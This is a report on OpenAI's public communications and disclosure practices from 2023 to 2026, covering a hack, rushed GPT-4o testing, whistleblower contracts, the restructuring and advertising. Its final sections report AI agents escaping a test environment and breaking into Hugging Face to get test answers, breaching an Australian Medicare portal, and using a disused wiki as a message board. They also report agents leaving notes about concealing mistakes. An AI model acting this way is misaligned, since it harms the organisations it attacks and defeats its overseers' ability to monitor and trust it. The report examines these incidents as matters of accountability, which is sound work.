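A month later the New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the article. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Two people familiar with the incident said the executives made this decision because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because they believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government.

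Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that its real motives were political. Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, but did not say which.

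Bourgeois's statement contradicts Aschenbrenner on why he was dismissed. The blogger Zvi acknowledges in *OpenAI #8*, his review of the affair, that the published details of the dismissal come largely from Aschenbrenner, and no independent evidence settles the matter. Bourgeois joined in March 2024, so she had no part in the decision to keep the breach quiet and probably relied on colleagues for what she said about the memo. Her published remarks do not explain that decision.

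The executives' reasons for staying silent are respectable if a company has a duty to tell only the people whose data a hacker has taken, but they are weaker for a company that describes its technology as potentially dangerous to everyone. The breach happened before Held promised to be forthright, but OpenAI kept it quiet for nearly four months after her promise.

### The GPT-4o tests

On 12 July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the May launch date. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was the first big trial of its new protocol for catastrophic risks. Employees had complained about the timetable, according to the article. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said "we basically failed at the process" and that leaders had planned the launch party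 before they knew whether the model was safe.

Held replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. Her answer was the fullest that any of the three spokeswomen gave that summer. It was close to forthright, though the promise of more time is somewhat at odds with the claim that OpenAI hadn't cut corners.

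A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed to the Post that they had taken one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested. The team had also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. Even the employees who objected had expected GPT-4o to pass. The dispute was therefore more about whether OpenAI would follow its own procedure under commercial pressure than about whether this model was dangerous.

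Some of the criticism was overstated. In August, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman that employees had admitted OpenAI "skirted" safety protocols. In the article, the preparedness team member had said the opposite: "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]."

OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The company's rules allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. The report let outsiders see the ratings, but too late to question them before people were using the product. Murati later testified that Altman had misled her about whether a new model needed a safety review. Her testimony makes the employees' complaint about pressure slightly more credible, although she is not known to have meant GPT-4o.

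### The complaint to the SEC

The day after its report on the tests, the Washington Post published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), which reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The article quotes a letter alleging that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower compensation and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

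Wong, who was promoted a month later, said on OpenAI's behalf, "Our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures," and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. But the complaint was about contracts, which can discourage people from speaking even when a separate policy allows it. Wong did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of compensation.

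The 2024 release partly supports each side. It stated that employees could still give information to any state or federal agency, which counts against the claim about consent, at least for people who signed that version. It named two employment agencies as examples but did not mention the SEC. It also made employees waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. This resembles the alleged waiver, but whether it would have covered an SEC reward is a legal question. The complaint also covered other agreements, including those that staff signed while still employed.

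Grassley (2024) asked Altman to say by 15 August whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and to supply copies of the new agreements. It is unclear how the company answered, or whether the SEC opened an investigation. OpenAI revised its whistleblower policy that October and has published it. The company says the policy forbids retaliation and makes clear that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. This substantially supports Wong's claim as it applies to later employees, but it does not show what the policy contained when she cited it in July.

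## The restructuring, advertising and the agent incidents, 2024 to 2026

### The restructuring

OpenAI spent much of the next year in a dispute over who should control it. In 2019 the original nonprofit had set up a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm and capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders, and they used their control to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

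On 25 September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake but lose control of the business. A spokesperson replied, "The non-profit is core to our mission and will continue to exist." Reuters had not reported that the nonprofit would close, and the reply did not address control, perhaps because OpenAI had not settled its plans.

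OpenAI made its case for the change on 27 December, in a post titled *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*. The company said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. Under the plan, the new corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit would receive a large shareholding and spend its money on charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

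Musk was already suing to stop the change. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in his case, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Another group, which included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI told the former employees that the nonprofit would remain, and pointed out that its competitor Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never been controlled by a nonprofit.

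On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of the plan. Taylor, the board's chair, announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the company, wording that made the reversal sound as if nothing had changed. Altman was more open in his letter to employees, writing that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. It is unclear whether Bourgeois spoke for the company on any of this.

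Relations with the critics got worse that summer. As part of its defence against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. One was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some about a California AI safety bill. He called this intimidation. Kwon replied on X that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied taking money from Musk.

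Kwon's explanation would justify questions about Musk's money, but it does less to explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". The episode came less than 18 months after the company had apologised for exit agreements that discouraged criticism.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The two attorneys general let the deal proceed on conditions, one of which requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the foundation would restrain the company, because nearly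 the same people sat on both boards. The nonprofit still kept more power than OpenAI had proposed in December 2024, probably in large part because of outside pressure.

Musk's lawsuit, which was tried from late April into May 2026, did not undo the new structure. In September OpenAI was still preparing to go public, though Altman had said it would not do so before 2027, according to Forlini.

### Advertising under Rouch

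Rouch joined less than three weeks before the December 2024 post. Her first large campaign, a 60-second Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025, had a much simpler message. It used animated dots to depict human inventions, starting with fire and the wheel, and ended with people using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Rouch told The Verge that she wanted to reach the tens of millions of viewers who did not know AI at all. Held had described the aim of press relations in much the same way six months earlier.

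OpenAI launched a larger campaign for ChatGPT in the United States and Britain in late September 2025. Its short films showed someone cooking for a date, someone learning to do pull-ups, and a brother and sister planning a road trip, each with ChatGPT's help. Briggs had stood in for Rouch for part of that summer, so the campaign was probably not Rouch's work alone.

Neither campaign mentioned risk. Advertisements seldom do unless the law requires it, and a minute of television is too short to explain how a chatbot can go wrong. But the films presented ChatGPT as a source of personal advice a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over the advice ChatGPT gave their son. OpenAI responded to such concerns by launching parental controls in the same week as the films, in a separate announcement that far fewer people would have seen.

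Rouch spoke about risk more directly in February 2026, in a quarrel with Anthropic. OpenAI had said it would test advertising in ChatGPT. Anthropic then ran commercials in which an AI adviser interrupts a personal conversation to sell something, and promised that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry ads. Altman called the commercials funny but dishonest and said OpenAI would never advertise that way. Rouch replied on X that the real betrayal was control, not advertising, and accused Anthropic of treating powerful AI as too dangerous for ordinary people.

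Her argument is partly persuasive, since keeping the technology for a few is hard to reconcile with a mission to benefit everyone. But she treats caution as snobbery, although OpenAI also restricts what its models will do because it considers some uses too dangerous.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, six months after Rouch left, and Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the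 allegations. It is unclear whether the complaints cite any advertisement from Rouch's time, so they are not evidence about her campaigns.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

By the summer of 2026 Wong and Rouch had both left, and Lehane was running communications on an interim basis. In April he had said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that OpenAI needed to do much better at explaining why the technology would be good for people (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He had reason to worry about rhetoric, because a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home the week before. From July, however, people were mostly asking OpenAI for facts about its own accidents.

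The first concerned agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing some of them in a closed environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had attacked the company and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was.

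OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff first saw signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. If so, OpenAI acknowledged this within about three days of noticing, which is quick. It is more worrying that its agents had spent five days attacking another company and OpenAI did not notice until the victim had announced the attack.

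Critics complained more about how little OpenAI disclosed than about when it disclosed it. In its first post, OpenAI did not say what data the agents had reached or how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI's description of how the agents got in also differed from Hugging Face's. Toner, the former director, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left, asked for a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had been aware of what its subordinate agents were doing.

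An unnamed spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once a review was complete, but gave no date. Brockman faced journalists at a round table on 23 July but avoided their questions, saying the company was still investigating, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Hugging Face published a long technical account four days later. OpenAI, which had contributed to it, then added seven bullet points to its own post. In them, it disclosed that the agents had entered four accounts on four publicly available services. It also changed its description of an unnamed model from "pre-release", which had suggested that the public would soon be using it, to "internal-only prototype".

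Hugging Face was investigating the same events and published much more than OpenAI within two weeks, despite good reasons to wait for an investigation to finish. Early accounts are often wrong, and premature details about a security flaw can help other attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### The Australian Medicare portal

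OpenAI has a weaker defence in the Australian case. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past tests prompted by the Hugging Face incident, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

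OpenAI reported the breach in an email to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. The email was fairly candid. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way into the server, that it had seen no sign of access to patients' records, and that it was willing to brief the agency. But nobody at Services Australia read the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though OpenAI might have been expected to report a breach of a national health system by telephone.

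Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which stated, "We also should have handled our response better." The company promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Albanese then softened his tone, saying the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

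Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon instead. Kwon began with an apology and said that the response "was not good enough" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support laws making such reports mandatory. A witness from Anthropic said his company would have notified the government within days.

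Kwon had been in a similar position in 2024, over the equity clause in the exit agreements. In both cases OpenAI knew of a problem for weeks before it told the people affected, though there is no evidence that Kwon decided when to tell Australia.

### Late disclosure and the published cases

Between these two disclosures, another case came out against OpenAI's wishes. In early September, outsiders reported before the company did that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, using it as a message board. Reuters then reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This denial did not address what the leaders knew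 or when.

OpenAI also argued that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Next Web found this only partly right, because OpenAI had signed a European Union code that gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. But those reports go to regulators rather than the public, and a disused wiki full of odd messages fits neither category well.

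Within weeks OpenAI published a disclosure framework and the first six cases under it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose what to leave out.

By 16 October the company's page listed 19 cases. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI added four that week, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. The list does not fully show who was affected. One entry describes an agent taking 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI does not name. By 26 September the company had privately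 notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That figure counts organisations rather than cases, and one case can involve many organisations.

OpenAI deserves credit for the page. Several entries describe behaviour inside its own systems that outsiders would almost certainly not have discovered, such as agents leaving themselves notes about concealing mistakes. It also published a case from 6 October within ten days. Much of the earlier delay came from failing to notice what the agents had done, which is a fault in monitoring rather than in communications. The criticism that OpenAI disclosed incidents late is fair for the Medicare breach, where it had the facts and waited, and probably for the wiki, if Reuters is right, but it is much weaker for Hugging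 Face.

Altman has tended to describe the company's problem as a failure to explain itself. He told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI had done "a bad job" of communicating AI's benefits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*, and Umoh quotes him making a similar point about public misunderstanding of its approach to safety. That criticism is fair for the first post about Hugging Face, which left experts guessing, but not for the Australian case, where the government understood the problem well enough and objected to how long OpenAI had taken to report it.
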